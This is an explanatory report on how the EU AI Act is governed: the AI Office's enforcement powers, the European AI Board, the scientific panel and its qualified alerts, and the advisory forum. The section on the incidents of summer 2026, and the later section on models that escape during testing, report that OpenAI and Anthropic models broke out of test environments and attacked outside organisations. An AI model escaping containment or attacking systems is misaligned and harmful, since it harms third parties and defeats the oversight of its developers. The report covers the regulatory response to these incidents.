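# The European AI Board, the AI Act's scientific panel and its advisory forum

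## The AI Office and the bodies that advise it

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages. Only the European Commission, the EU's executive, can enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, and it does so through its AI Office. The Act creates three advisory bodies: the European AI Board, a scientific panel of independent experts and an advisory forum.

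### What the Act regulates

The Act has one set of rules for AI systems and another for general-purpose AI models. A system is a working product, such as a chatbot or a program that sorts job applications. According to the European Commission's answers to common questions, a model is a component of a system and becomes one only once a developer adds other parts, such as a user interface.

The European Commission's *AI Act* page sets out four levels of risk for AI systems, with stricter duties at higher levels. The highest level covers nine banned practices, including social scoring, the untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases and, since 2 December 2026, "nudification" apps. The next level covers high-risk uses such as scoring exams, screening job applicants and deciding who gets a loan. The provider of a high-risk system (the company or body that develops it and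 places it on the EU market) will have to manage its risks, check the quality of its data and allow for human oversight. Chatbots and deepfakes are subject to disclosure rules. All other systems are free of obligations, and an estimate from when the Act was first proposed put their share at 85%.

A general-purpose AI model can do a wide range of tasks and fit into many different products. This definition sets no numerical threshold, so the Commission's guidelines provide an indicator. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model meets it if training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) and the model can generate language, images or video.

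The strictest duties apply to models with systemic risk, which is specific to the most capable general-purpose models and could have large effects across the EU. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives examples including cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation of people, models that escape human control, incidents with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials, and harm to fundamental rights.

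Under the European Commission's text of *Article 51*, a model can enter this category in two ways. It may have "high impact capabilities", judged with technical tools and benchmarks, or the Commission may decide that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Commission can make that decision on its own initiative or after a qualified alert (a formal warning from the scientific panel). A model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations in total, a hundred times the indicator for general-purpose models. The Commission can change this threshold as hardware and algorithms improve. Training compute is only a stand-in for capability, so a developer with efficient methods could build a very capable model without crossing the threshold. The Commission could still designate such a model individually.

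Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content, though providers of open-source models are exempt from some of these duties. Providers of models with systemic risk must also notify the Commission, evaluate their models, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack. Most of these providers have signed a voluntary code of practice that sets out ways to meet their duties.

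### A function of the Commission

The Act defines the AI Office as the Commission's "function" of contributing to the implementation, monitoring and supervision of AI rules, not as an agency with its own legal identity. The same definition, reproduced in the annotated *Article 75* on the website artificialintelligenceact.eu, adds that any reference to the AI Office is a reference to the Commission. Decisions that the Act assigns to the Office are therefore legally the Commission's, and the advisory bodies' advice to the Office is advice to the Commission. The Office's staff and money also come through the Commission and the EU budget.

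### Who enforces what

Marcelin (2026), in *Enforcement of the AI Act*, a briefing for the European Parliament's research service, describes the result as a hybrid: the Commission alone enforces the rules on general-purpose models, while national regulators enforce most of the rules on systems. These regulators are the market surveillance authorities. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's privacy watchdog for its own institutions, does the same job where those institutions use AI. After the amendments of July 2026, the division looks like this:

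| Subject of supervision | Enforcer |
|---|---|
| General-purpose AI models | AI Office |
| AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company or corporate group | AI Office, with exceptions |
| AI systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine | AI Office |
| AI systems of EU institutions and agencies | European Data Protection Supervisor |
| Other AI systems | National market surveillance authorities |

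The AI Office gained exclusive authority over certain AI systems through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments in force since 27 July 2026. The AI Act's original wording, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, let the Office supervise a system if the same provider had developed both the system and its model, but did not make that power exclusive. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) makes the Office "exclusively competent" for such systems, including when the model and the system come from two companies in the same group. The Omnibus also gave the Office authority over AI systems inside very large online platforms and search engines, a category from the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online services.

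The AI Office therefore supervises a chatbot that a model developer runs on its own model. National authorities supervise unrelated software firms that build assistants on the same model, and organisations that only use the developer's chatbot in their work. Even where one company makes both the model and the system, national authorities remain responsible for critical infrastructure, the administration of justice, regulated products such as medical devices, and certain systems that law enforcement, border authorities and financial institutions provide.

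In exchange, national authorities gained the right to send the AI Office a reasoned request to act when they have good grounds to suspect an infringement by a company under its supervision. The Office must take "utmost account" of the request and reply within four months, but it may decline if it gives reasons. An older provision, still in the European Commission's text of *Article 75*, applies when an authority cannot finish investigating a high-risk system because it lacks information about the underlying model. The Office must then enforce access to that information and pass on what it considers relevant within 30 days.

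The AI Office now has wide investigative powers over the systems it supervises. Its officials may enter business premises, copy records and seal rooms, and the Office may impose daily penalty payments on a company that refuses to cooperate. The detailed procedure was still unfinished in the autumn. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, responded to a draft on 19 November in its *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026).

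The Omnibus also postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems, to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as recruitment and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Until then, national authorities mainly enforce the Act's bans and disclosure rules. Member states had until 2 August 2025 to name their authorities and a single point of contact, but Marcelin found that the Commission's list included only eight of the 27 contact points in March 2026.

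### The Commission's powers over model providers

The Omnibus did not change the Commission's powers over providers of general-purpose models. Those powers have applied since 2 August 2026, a year after the providers' duties began to apply. Providers of models on the market before 2 August 2025 have longer to comply, generally until 2 August 2027 according to WSGR Data Advisor, a law-firm publication.

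In practice, the process begins with informal talks, which the AI Office calls technical compliance dialogues and has held with providers since 2025. The European Commission describes these as its "first tool of choice", with the formal powers reserved for cases the talks do not resolve. The Office may also open a structured dialogue before each of the formal steps below.

**Requests for information.** Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the European Commission may demand the documentation that the Act obliges a provider to keep, and any further information it needs to judge compliance. The request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and the fines for wrong or incomplete answers. The scientific panel can ask the Commission to send such a request when the panel needs the information for its tasks, but the Commission may refuse.

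The AI Office may test a provider's model itself if the documents do not settle whether the provider complies. It may also test a model to investigate systemic risks, in particular after a qualified alert, without first showing that the documents were insufficient. *Article 92* requires the Office to consult the Board beforehand, but not to obtain its consent. The Commission can demand access through an application programming interface (which lets one program use another) or by other technical means, including access to source code. It can appoint outside experts to do the testing, including members of the scientific panel.

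The Commission may then ask the provider to comply with its obligations, to reduce a systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Under Article 93, it can ask a provider to reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern", whereas withdrawal need only be necessary and appropriate. If the provider offers commitments during the dialogue, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

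A provider that ignores a request under Articles 91 to 93 risks a fine. *Article 101* caps the fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit is the higher one for companies with turnover above €500 million, so a company with turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. The European Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules, withholds information, refuses access to a model or fails to carry out a requested measure. It must first send the provider its preliminary findings and hear its response. The Court of Justice of the European Union can cancel, lower or raise the fine.

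### Staff

Published figures for the AI Office's staff differ, mainly because they count different things. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, said in a parliamentary answer that the whole Office had more than 140 people, over 40 of them in the AI safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). Shortly before the August start date, The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* put the unit that evaluates the most advanced models at 36. This is probably the same safety unit, counted at another date or in another way, though neither report explains the difference. McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, wrote on 31 July that the Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. If they come on top of the 140, the total will be close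 to 180.

Five members of the European Parliament from different political groups warned the Commission in May 2026 that the Office's resources were not keeping pace with its tasks. In response, the Omnibus added a paragraph that entitles the Office to "adequate resources", but it specifies no number and leaves the budget procedure unchanged. Before August, the Office and its outside evaluators also had trouble getting access to some leading models, including Anthropic's Mythos, according to The Next Web. Providers could refuse access without penalty at the time, but now they risk a fine.

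### The three advisory bodies

The AI Act creates three advisory bodies, none of which can compel a provider to do anything. The European AI Board (Article 65) represents the member states and advises them and the Commission. The scientific panel (Article 68) consists of experts independent of governments and companies, and advises the AI Office and, on request, national authorities. The advisory forum (Article 67) represents industry, civil society and academia, and advises the Board and the Commission.

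### Timeline, 2024 to June 2026

- **24 January 2024:** The Commission adopts the decision that provides for the AI Office.
- **1 August 2024:** The AI Act enters into force.
- **2 February 2025:** The first eight bans start to apply.
- **2 August 2025:** The duties of general-purpose model providers and the rules on governance start to apply.
- **19 November 2025:** The Commission proposes the amendments in the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025).
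- **16 June 2026:** Parliament adopts its position on the Omnibus by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).
- **29 June 2026:** The Council, which represents the member states' governments, approves the Omnibus.

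## The European AI Board and the member states

The European AI Board, the member states' advisory body, held a preparatory meeting in June 2024, before the AI Act entered into force. Its first official meeting was on 10 September 2024, according to Stieffatre's *AI Board holds first orientation meeting*. The Board had met ten times by the end of November 2026.

### Members, observers and votes

Each member state appoints one representative for three years and can renew the appointment once. The European Commission's *Article 65* requires the representative to have enough authority at home to coordinate the national bodies that apply the Act. A recital (an explanatory passage in the law), reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 66*, lets governments choose anyone from a public entity who has that authority. A country can therefore send a ministry official instead of someone from the regulator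 that enforces the Act.

The European Data Protection Supervisor attends as an observer, as do Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway under the Board's *Rules of Procedure of the European Artificial Intelligence Board* (2024). Observers may join the discussion but cannot vote, and the chair can exclude them from an item if members ask. The AI Office can admit other countries with the agreement of the Board and the Commission's departments. Ukraine first attended on 24 October 2025, according to *Ukraine joins the European AI Board* (2025) by its Ministry of Digital Transformation. Moldova followed in June 2026, according to Digital Watch's *EU AI Board reviews AI Act implementation and tech sovereignty agenda*.

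In January 2026 the EU's data protection authorities recommended observer status for the European Data Protection Board, which brings together national privacy regulators (their opinion is described in Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*). After the July amendments, Article 65 still named only the Supervisor as an observer.

Each country has one vote. The Board aims for consensus, and the chair can declare a document adopted if nobody objects. Any member can demand a formal vote, which passes with a simple majority of all members (14 of 27). Changing the rules of procedure requires two-thirds (18).

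The Board can also decide in writing between meetings. Members then have at least five working days to vote, and silence counts as agreement, so a document can pass even if most governments never reply. However, 14 members can stop the procedure and force a meeting.

The AI Office attends the Board's meetings without a vote, but it also serves as the Board's secretariat. Under the 2024 rules it convenes the meetings, drafts the agenda in consultation with the chair, sends out the papers a week ahead and writes the minutes. The chair or a simple majority of members can require a meeting, three countries together can ask for an agenda item, and the Board can change the agenda when the meeting opens. Still, members work largely from papers prepared by the AI Office, the body they are advising.

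### Tasks and legal weight

The Board's tasks appear in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 66* as things it "may in particular" do. It may:

- help national authorities coordinate their work and share expertise;
- advise on how the Commission enforces the rules for general-purpose models;
- issue opinions on codes of practice, guidelines, standards and the review of the Act;
- give the Commission its opinion on qualified alerts from the scientific panel;
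- support regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test AI systems under a regulator's supervision;
- advise on international matters and help the Commission promote AI literacy.

The Board can issue opinions at the Commission's request or on its own initiative. Article 66 does not oblige the Commission to ask for them, but other provisions create firmer duties:

| Matter | What the Act provides |
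|---|---|
| Testing a general-purpose model | The Commission must consult the Board first |
| Acting on a qualified alert | The Commission must inform the Board first |
| Judging whether a code of practice is adequate | The Commission must take "utmost account" of the Board's opinion |
| Promoting AI literacy | The Board must adopt recommendations |
| Changing the list of high-risk uses; trends in competitiveness and skills | The Board may give an opinion |

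None of these opinions binds the Commission, even where it must take "utmost account" of them.

The Board had a stronger role in assessing codes of practice until the Digital Omnibus took effect in July 2026. Under the old text, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 56* prints alongside the new, the AI Office and the Board both assessed each code and published their findings. The two were not equal, since only a negative finding by the AI Office allowed the Commission to replace an inadequate code with common rules. Now the Commission makes a single assessment after hearing from the Board, which no longer makes a separate finding.

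The Omnibus also gave the Board its duty on AI literacy. The European Parliament and Council weakened companies' obligation to train their staff in AI, and in the same article told the Board to recommend common objectives for the Commission and the member states.

### Sub-groups

Sub-groups do much of the detailed work. The AI Office chairs all of them under the 2024 rules, and their members may elect a co-chair. The Act requires two permanent sub-groups, one for market surveillance authorities and one for notifying authorities, which approve and monitor the organisations that certify high-risk products.

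The market surveillance group is also the Act's "administrative cooperation group", a type of body that EU product law uses to coordinate national inspectors. It can adopt recommendations, and only market surveillance authorities and the Commission may attend its meetings. In a letter of 28 July 2025, *Member States’ nominations for ‘Phase III’ AI Board sub-groups*, the European Commission's AI Office asked each country to nominate one technical-level official and a substitute for each permanent group.

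The letter went out five days before the deadline for naming national authorities. The AI Office advised countries that had not finished naming theirs to nominate people provisionally from the authorities they expected to choose. Most countries were still missing from the Commission's list of contact points the following March, so some of these provisional arrangements probably lasted well beyond the autumn.

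Other sub-groups cover subjects such as general-purpose models, sandboxes and standards. The European Commission publishes the documents that the Board has endorsed, several of which began in these groups. One, written with the EU's medical devices experts, answers questions about how the AI Act fits with the rules for medical devices. Another, based on a survey, reports where national delegations see a need for new or clearer standards. Each delegation consulted its authorities, industry and researchers before sending a single response. These documents give companies and authorities practical guidance but create no new obligations.

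### A meeting in March 2025

The minutes of the Board's third meeting, in the European Commission's *AI Board meeting* (2025), are more detailed than the short news items on later meetings. The Board met in Brussels on 24 March 2025 from 10.00 to 16.45, with Poland in the chair. The list of participants includes 26 member states (all except Romania), the three European Economic Area observers and the European Data Protection Supervisor.

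Members first discussed how countries were setting up their national authorities, and described a lack of resources and difficulty finding technical experts. Virkkunen then presented the Commission's plans for the AI Continent Action Plan, a programme to promote AI in Europe. After that, the AI Office reported on its guidelines and on the third draft of the code for general-purpose models, and its safety team briefed members on recent technical developments.

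Several members asked for more consultation of the member states and longer consultation periods. The AI Office scheduled two online briefings for April, one on the draft code and one on guidelines about the Act's bans and its definition of an AI system, but the minutes record no promise of longer periods.

The formal decisions mostly concerned the Board's own work. By consensus, members approved joint measures to explain the Act to companies, adopted terms of reference for several sub-groups, and created a new sub-group to review the rules of procedure. They postponed a decision on requests from the secretariats of two European Parliament committees to become observers.

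The minutes rarely attribute a view to a country. They refer to "several AI Board members", and members agreed at the meeting that anyone who wanted their position recorded would have to say so when they spoke. This makes it hard for outsiders to tell which governments disagreed with the Commission, or whether any did.

### The labelling code from start to finish

Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark its output in a form that machines can detect. Organisations that use such systems professionally must label deepfakes and some texts on matters of public interest. The code of practice on marking and labelling offers them a voluntary way to meet these duties.

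The AI Office opened its call for participants on 4 September 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission and AI Board adopted Code of Practice* (2026). The Board decided to set up a sub-group on transparency to accompany the work. In *Member States’ nominations AI Board sub-group on transparency* (2025), Lucilla Sioli, the head of the AI Office, asked each country for one expert and one substitute from the relevant ministries. She dated the letter 24 September but signed it on 3 October, which left governments 12 days to reply. The group was due to first meet on 23 October.

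Member states could comment on the code but did not write it. The AI Office appointed six independent experts to lead the drafting, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. The experts consulted more than 187 participants from industry, academia, civil society and governments in three rounds.

The experts presented their second draft at the Board's seventh meeting, on 20 March 2026. The draft included contributions that member states had sent through the Board, along with feedback from hundreds of others, according to the European Commission's *Seventh AI Board meeting* (2026). The European Commission (2026) accepted written comments on the draft until 30 March.

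The Commission published the final code on 10 June 2026, and the Board reviewed it the next day at its eighth meeting.

A month later, the Board formally assessed the code and found it adequate on 9 July, a day after the Commission did, according to the law firm Reed Smith (2026). Companies that follow the code can rely on it to demonstrate compliance throughout the EU, and regulators may count this in their favour when setting fines. However, following the code is not conclusive proof of compliance, and the authorities can still investigate.

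This assessment gave the Board leverage in principle. Companies' signatures were conditional on positive findings from both the Commission and the Board, according to the European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026). But the Board could use this leverage only by rejecting a finished code less than four weeks before the labelling duties began to apply on 2 August. It did not meet between 11 June and 17 September, so it probably adopted the assessment in writing, with silence counting as agreement. It probably did the same with its assessment of the code for general-purpose models on 1 August 2025, which also fell between meetings.

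Member states had access to the drafters from autumn 2025, and some of their contributions went into the second draft. It is unclear how much they changed, because the Commission did not report in its meeting summaries which countries commented, what they asked for, or which requests the experts rejected. A government may have secured an important change, or the comments may have mostly repeated what companies and civil society had already proposed.

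### From a rotating to an elected chair

The chair must be one of the member states' representatives. So far the post has followed the presidency of the Council, which passes to another country every six months. The 2024 rules named Hungary, Poland and Denmark as chairs until the end of 2025 and required the Board to settle a permanent procedure by 1 January 2026. The Board missed that date, and Cyprus and then Ireland chaired it in 2026.

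The reform began with a sub-group that members created in March 2025 at the suggestion of one representative, unnamed in the minutes. *EU Commission's influence in AI regulatory body facing challenge*, an article by the regulatory news service MLex, reported that Austria was pushing for a major overhaul that could limit the Commission's influence and empower an elected chair. Later that year, *EU AI regulators' body set for staged reform* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the first election could take place as early as December 2025.

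The Board did not endorse new rules until 18 November 2026, and they will apply from its next meeting, expected in early March 2027. Members will then elect the chair for a two-year term. The European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026) announces the change without giving reasons, so Austria's reported aims are the best available clue to the motive.

The main argument for election is continuity. Poland, Denmark, Cyprus and Ireland each held the chair for two meetings, while the AI Office's staff stayed in place. With four meetings a year, as in 2025 and 2026, an elected chair would lead about eight. That is long enough to follow a code of practice from first draft to assessment and to learn the files well enough to challenge the secretariat. Members could also choose a chair for their expertise.

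Rotation has advantages too. It avoids a contest between governments and eventually gives every country a turn, whereas an election could leave one country in the chair for two years. The work may also be harder for small administrations to take on, since the 2024 rules provide no pay for taking part in meetings. Rotation also connects the Board with Council negotiations. In March 2026, for instance, Cyprus briefed members on the Omnibus talks it was leading. This last advantage is fairly weak, because the country holding the presidency could give the same briefing as an ordinary member.

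An elected chair will still depend on the AI Office in some respects. The Act makes the Office the Board's secretariat and has it prepare the agenda, and the Board cannot change that through its own rules. But the Act does not say who chairs the sub-groups. The Office has that role only under the Board's rules, so 18 member states could give it to one of their own representatives.

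## The scientific panel and its qualified alerts

The scientific panel gives the AI Office technical advice on general-purpose AI models. It can also send the Office a qualified alert about a particular model, which neither the Board nor the advisory forum can do. Article 68 of the AI Act creates the panel, and the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), a binding implementing act, fills in the details.

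Besides issuing alerts, the panel helps the AI Office develop tests and benchmarks, and advises it on which models carry systemic risk. Market surveillance authorities can ask for the panel's help with their own cases, but the request goes through the AI Office, which has two weeks to decide whether it is necessary and proportionate.

### Members

The Commission invited applications from 16 June to 14 September 2025 and appointed 60 experts to the scientific panel on 1 June 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). By then, model providers' duties had applied for ten months, and the Commission's enforcement powers were due to take effect two months later.

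The scientific panel can have up to 60 members, who serve renewable two-year terms. Candidates needed a PhD or equivalent experience, and proven expertise in at least one relevant area, such as model evaluation, cyberattacks or the measurement of training compute.

Under the regulation, the panel should include one to three nationals of each EU country and of Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, provided that qualified people apply. At least four-fifths of the panel, or 48 of 60 members, must come from these countries, and 49 do, according to the European Commission's list. Every EU country has at least one national on the panel, and Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, Poland, Spain and Sweden have three each. Liechtenstein has none. The other 11 experts include two each from Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States.

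These experts serve in a personal capacity, not as representatives of their countries, and Article 68, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, forbids them to seek or take instructions from anyone. Most work at universities. ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers, counts ten of its people among the 60. Others come from independent research groups and civil society. One is Mantas Mazeika of the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a US non-profit, which announced his appointment in *Mantas Mazeika Appointed to the EU AI Act Scientific Panel* (2026).

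The panel nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair. Under the regulation, the members recommend candidates for both posts and the Commission appoints them. Ó hÉigeartaigh is a professor at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. According to the University of Cambridge, four other panel members work or have worked there.

### Independence from AI companies

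Article 10 of the regulation requires experts to be independent of every provider of AI systems or general-purpose models. During their term they may be "neither an employee nor in a contractual relationship with such a provider". The article qualifies this ban with the words "which could affect their independence, impartiality and objectivity". The European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest* (2025) repeated the ban without those words and made it take effect from the day a candidate applied.

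The qualifier matters because "contractual relationship" is a very broad term. Read literally, the call excludes anyone who pays for a chatbot subscription, whereas the regulation excludes them only if the contract could affect their judgement. The regulation is the binding text, so a trivial contract probably does not disqualify a member. It is less clear whether a paid contract to test a developer's models would, and the regulation gives no examples. *AI model providers see EU Commission finalize panel of scientific experts* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that the Commission had significantly changed the provisions on conflicts of interest, among others, since an earlier draft.

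Both texts cover the expert's own job and contracts, and neither mentions contracts held by the expert's employer. The ban therefore does not clearly apply to someone who works for a non-profit that tests models for a developer.

The Commission mainly requires experts to disclose such ties. The declaration form covers jobs, consultancy, advisory roles and research support over the past five years, including research support for the expert's organisation. The Commission rejects candidates who leave out the details, but declaring an interest does not automatically exclude anyone. It publishes members' declarations alongside their biographies.

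A stricter rule that banned all links to industry could exclude many of the people with practical experience of testing the most advanced models.

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) is more concerned about such links. ICCL's *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* argues that AI companies have spent years funding think tanks and academics to influence regulators indirectly, so the Commission cannot "actively manage" conflicts of interest as the Act requires. It also warns that companies could get enforcement decisions overturned in court if the panel is not objectively impartial.

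A member with a conflict of interest has one vote in 60, but could have much more influence as rapporteur (the member who leads a task). The regulation therefore requires the Commission to consider conflicts when it assigns tasks. If the Commission hires a member to test a model and this could compromise their work on another panel task, the Commission must give that other task to someone else.

### How an alert works

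Under Article 90, the panel can issue an alert if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk in Article 51 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, 2026).

Suppose a company releases a model trained with 6 × 10^24 floating-point operations. This is below the 10^25 threshold, so the law does not presume that the model has high-impact capabilities. A panel member tests it and finds that it is as good at breaking into corporate networks as models that the Commission already treats as having systemic risk. This would support an alert on the second ground. If the member also learned that criminals were using the model against European hospitals, the panel could cite the first ground too.

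The member drafts an alert with the provider's contact details, the relevant facts and the reasons for the panel's suspicion. At least 31 of the 60 members must then approve it, because the regulation requires a majority of all members. A vote of 30 to 5 with 25 absent would therefore fail. However, the regulation also requires the panel's voting rules to include a silence procedure. If that procedure covers alerts, members who do not reply could help an alert pass.

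Suppose the panel sends an alert through the AI Office's secure channel on 1 March 2027. If the alert is complete, the Office has two weeks to process it, until 15 March. If the Office asks for more information on 10 March and receives it on 31 March, the two weeks start on 31 March and end on 14 April, more than six weeks after the panel sent the alert. The regulation does not limit how often the Office can ask for more information, or specify what happens if it misses the deadline.

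The Office can then close the alert or use the Commission's powers under Articles 91 to 93 to demand information, test the model or request changes. Before using these powers, it must inform the Board. The Office and the Joint Research Centre (the Commission's in-house science service) then appoint a rapporteur and two contributors from the panel to advise on the measures. An alert can also lead the Commission to designate the model as having systemic risk.

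The regulation does not require the Office to give reasons for closing an alert, although the Office must give reasons when it refuses the panel's requests for documents or a national authority's request for help. The Office also does not have to tell the Board about an alert it closes. The Board may give opinions on alerts, but it could remain unaware of those the Office closes.

### How far the panel can act alone

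Members can start work on an alert at any time without the Commission's permission. Other steps need more support:

| Step | What it takes |
|---|---|
| Start preparing an alert | The initiative of panel members |
| Hold a hearing with outside stakeholders | A request from three members, then the chair and the secretariat |
| Seek documents from a provider | An appointed rapporteur, the backing of 20 members and the AI Office's consent |
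| Issue an alert | The approval of 31 members |
| Act on an alert | A decision by the AI Office |

Money is one constraint. Rapporteurs and contributors receive pay only for tasks the AI Office requests. Members who prepare an alert on their own initiative can be reimbursed for travel but are otherwise unpaid. The work could be considerable, since they would have to collect technical evidence and persuade dozens of colleagues with full-time jobs elsewhere.

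Access to evidence is a bigger problem. Only a rapporteur can ask the AI Office to obtain a provider's documents, and only the Commission can appoint one, after consulting the panel's chair. Under the regulation, the Commission "may" appoint a rapporteur for each task, so members who start an alert themselves have no guarantee of getting one.

Even if a request for documents has a rapporteur and the backing of 20 members (a third of the panel), the panel must show that it cannot do the task without the documents and is asking for no more than it needs. The Office has two weeks to decide, again counted from when the request is complete. It can refuse the request in order to protect trade secrets, or withhold documents it has already obtained if it sees a security risk.

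If the Office agrees, only the rapporteur and the contributors may see the documents. With two contributors, the usual number, three people would have access. At least 28 other members would have to vote for the alert without reading the documents, relying on their colleagues' account. The restriction protects confidential information, but it makes a majority harder to reach when the public evidence is weak.

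The AI Office also runs the panel's secretariat, jointly with the Joint Research Centre. The panel adopts its rules of procedure by majority vote, but only on the secretariat's proposal and with its agreement. The Office can dismiss members who break the independence rules. None of these powers lets the Office block an alert that 31 members support. The panel is most independent when it can rely on published research, its own tests of released models or evidence from hearings, and least so when the important facts are in a company's internal records.

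### The incidents of summer 2026

The panel's first major issue was a series of loss-of-control incidents, in which models acted outside the limits their developers had set. OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had left a testing environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic reported that its model Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

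*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that by late September, less than two months after its enforcement powers took effect, the Commission had sent its first formal requests for information to more than 30 providers. These covered how companies protect their models against attack, allow outside testing and monitor models after release. Requests about the incidents themselves followed in October.

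On 9 October the panel held a special meeting with Virkkunen, the Commissioner responsible. It discussed the incidents, the monitorability of models (how well people can follow what a model is doing) and recursive self-improvement (AI helping to build more capable AI). Five days later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating the two companies. The AI Office had judged the documents the companies had provided voluntarily to be insufficient, according to a summary of that report in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

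The panel contributed questions to the requests. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the companies had to say when their models had breached containment, whether this had affected the EU, and what they had since changed in their risk assessments and safety practices. If these questions were in the requests that Euronews reported on 14 October, the panel produced them within five days.

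This work was useful, but the panel was probably not using its formal right to seek documents. The Commission describes the requests as the AI Office's own, with questions from the panel, and does not mention a rapporteur or the backing of 20 members. The regulation provides for access to documents that the Commission obtained at the panel's request, so members who only suggested questions may have no right to see the replies.

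The panel met in person for the first time on 23 November, in Brussels. The AI Office briefed members on its enforcement work and invited them to suggest future topics. The members then discussed the scope of their initial work on model evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Almost six months after the appointments, much of the panel's regular programme was still being planned.

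### Whether the panel has issued an alert

Neither the Commission's account of the November meeting nor its page on the panel mentions a qualified alert. The panel could have sent one confidentially, because the rules do not clearly require publication. The regulation requires the secretariat to publish members' names, CVs and declarations, the rules of procedure, the results of hearings, and the panel's "opinions or recommendations", but it does not list alerts.

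The call for applications refers to "recommendations, opinions or qualified alerts", which suggests that an alert is not an opinion. One could argue that it is, since alerting the AI Office is among the panel's tasks under Article 68. Even then, the Commission could withhold an alert to protect trade secrets or the EU's strategic interests. The public might still learn about an alert if the panel held a hearing to prepare it, because the conclusions of hearings must be public.

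There is also a practical reason why the panel may not have issued an alert. The AI Office already knew about the incidents and was questioning both companies, so an alert would have given it little new information. A complete alert would, however, have obliged the Office to take a decision within two weeks and given three panel members a formal role in any measures that followed.

### Models that escape during testing

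On the day of the special meeting, Virkkunen said the EU's existing rules were adequate to deal with rogue AI agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). The Commission's legal position is that providers of the most advanced models must assess and reduce systemic risks, including loss of control, "across the entire lifecycle of the model". On this view, the duties begin with the main training run, long before the model is released.

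The Commission's handling of an earlier incident also implies that the reporting duty can cover events during testing. In May, OpenAI models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. Soares reports that the Commission acknowledged OpenAI had failed to submit a report that the AI Act required.

Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that experts had yet to agree on how the Office can use its powers before a model's release. He described the Act as product legislation, built around concepts such as "placing on the market". A model that a company has never released does not fit easily into that framework, even if it breaks into a real organisation's systems. The Act also exempts research activities. However, Stanciuc cites a Bloomberg report in which people familiar with the matter said the incidents could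 still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

The two sides disagree most about when the duties start. If the duties apply from a model's first training run, the Commission can ask whether OpenAI and Anthropic assessed the risk of escape before their tests began. If they start at release, the Commission may have to show that the incidents reveal a problem with models already on the market. The Commission's reading fits the purpose of the rules better, since a model can cause serious harm before anyone sells it, but is harder to reconcile with the Act's wording on products and research.

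Even if the duties were read broadly, it would still be unclear which remedies are available. The Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but those measures do little about one that was never on sale. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, pointed out to Soares that a company could say it had shut the model down and moved to another. He suggested that regulators specify which safeguards they could demand, such as cutting off internet access until a company has fixed the problem. He also proposed checking whether OpenAI and Anthropic had kept their commitments under the code of practice they signed for general-purpose models, including the commitment to reassess risks after serious incidents.

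Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, believes the AI Office has the necessary legal powers but needs more political backing, staff and expertise to use them.

In early December the Commission was still assessing the two companies' replies. It could open formal proceedings that month or in January, according to the Bloomberg report.

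## The advisory forum of companies, civil society and researchers

The advisory forum gives companies, civil society groups and researchers a formal way to advise the Board and the Commission on the AI Act. Unlike the scientific panel, whose members must be independent of AI providers, the forum includes providers. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft all have seats, according to Brejlová's article *Česko bude mít hlas v poradním orgánu Unie k AI Actu* on the Czech news site Lupa.cz.

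### Membership and powers

Under *Article 67* of the AI Act, the European Commission appoints the forum's members from stakeholders with recognised expertise in AI. It must balance commercial and non-commercial interests and, among the commercial members, small and medium-sized enterprises and larger firms. The article sets no quotas, so the Commission has broad discretion to decide what counts as balanced.

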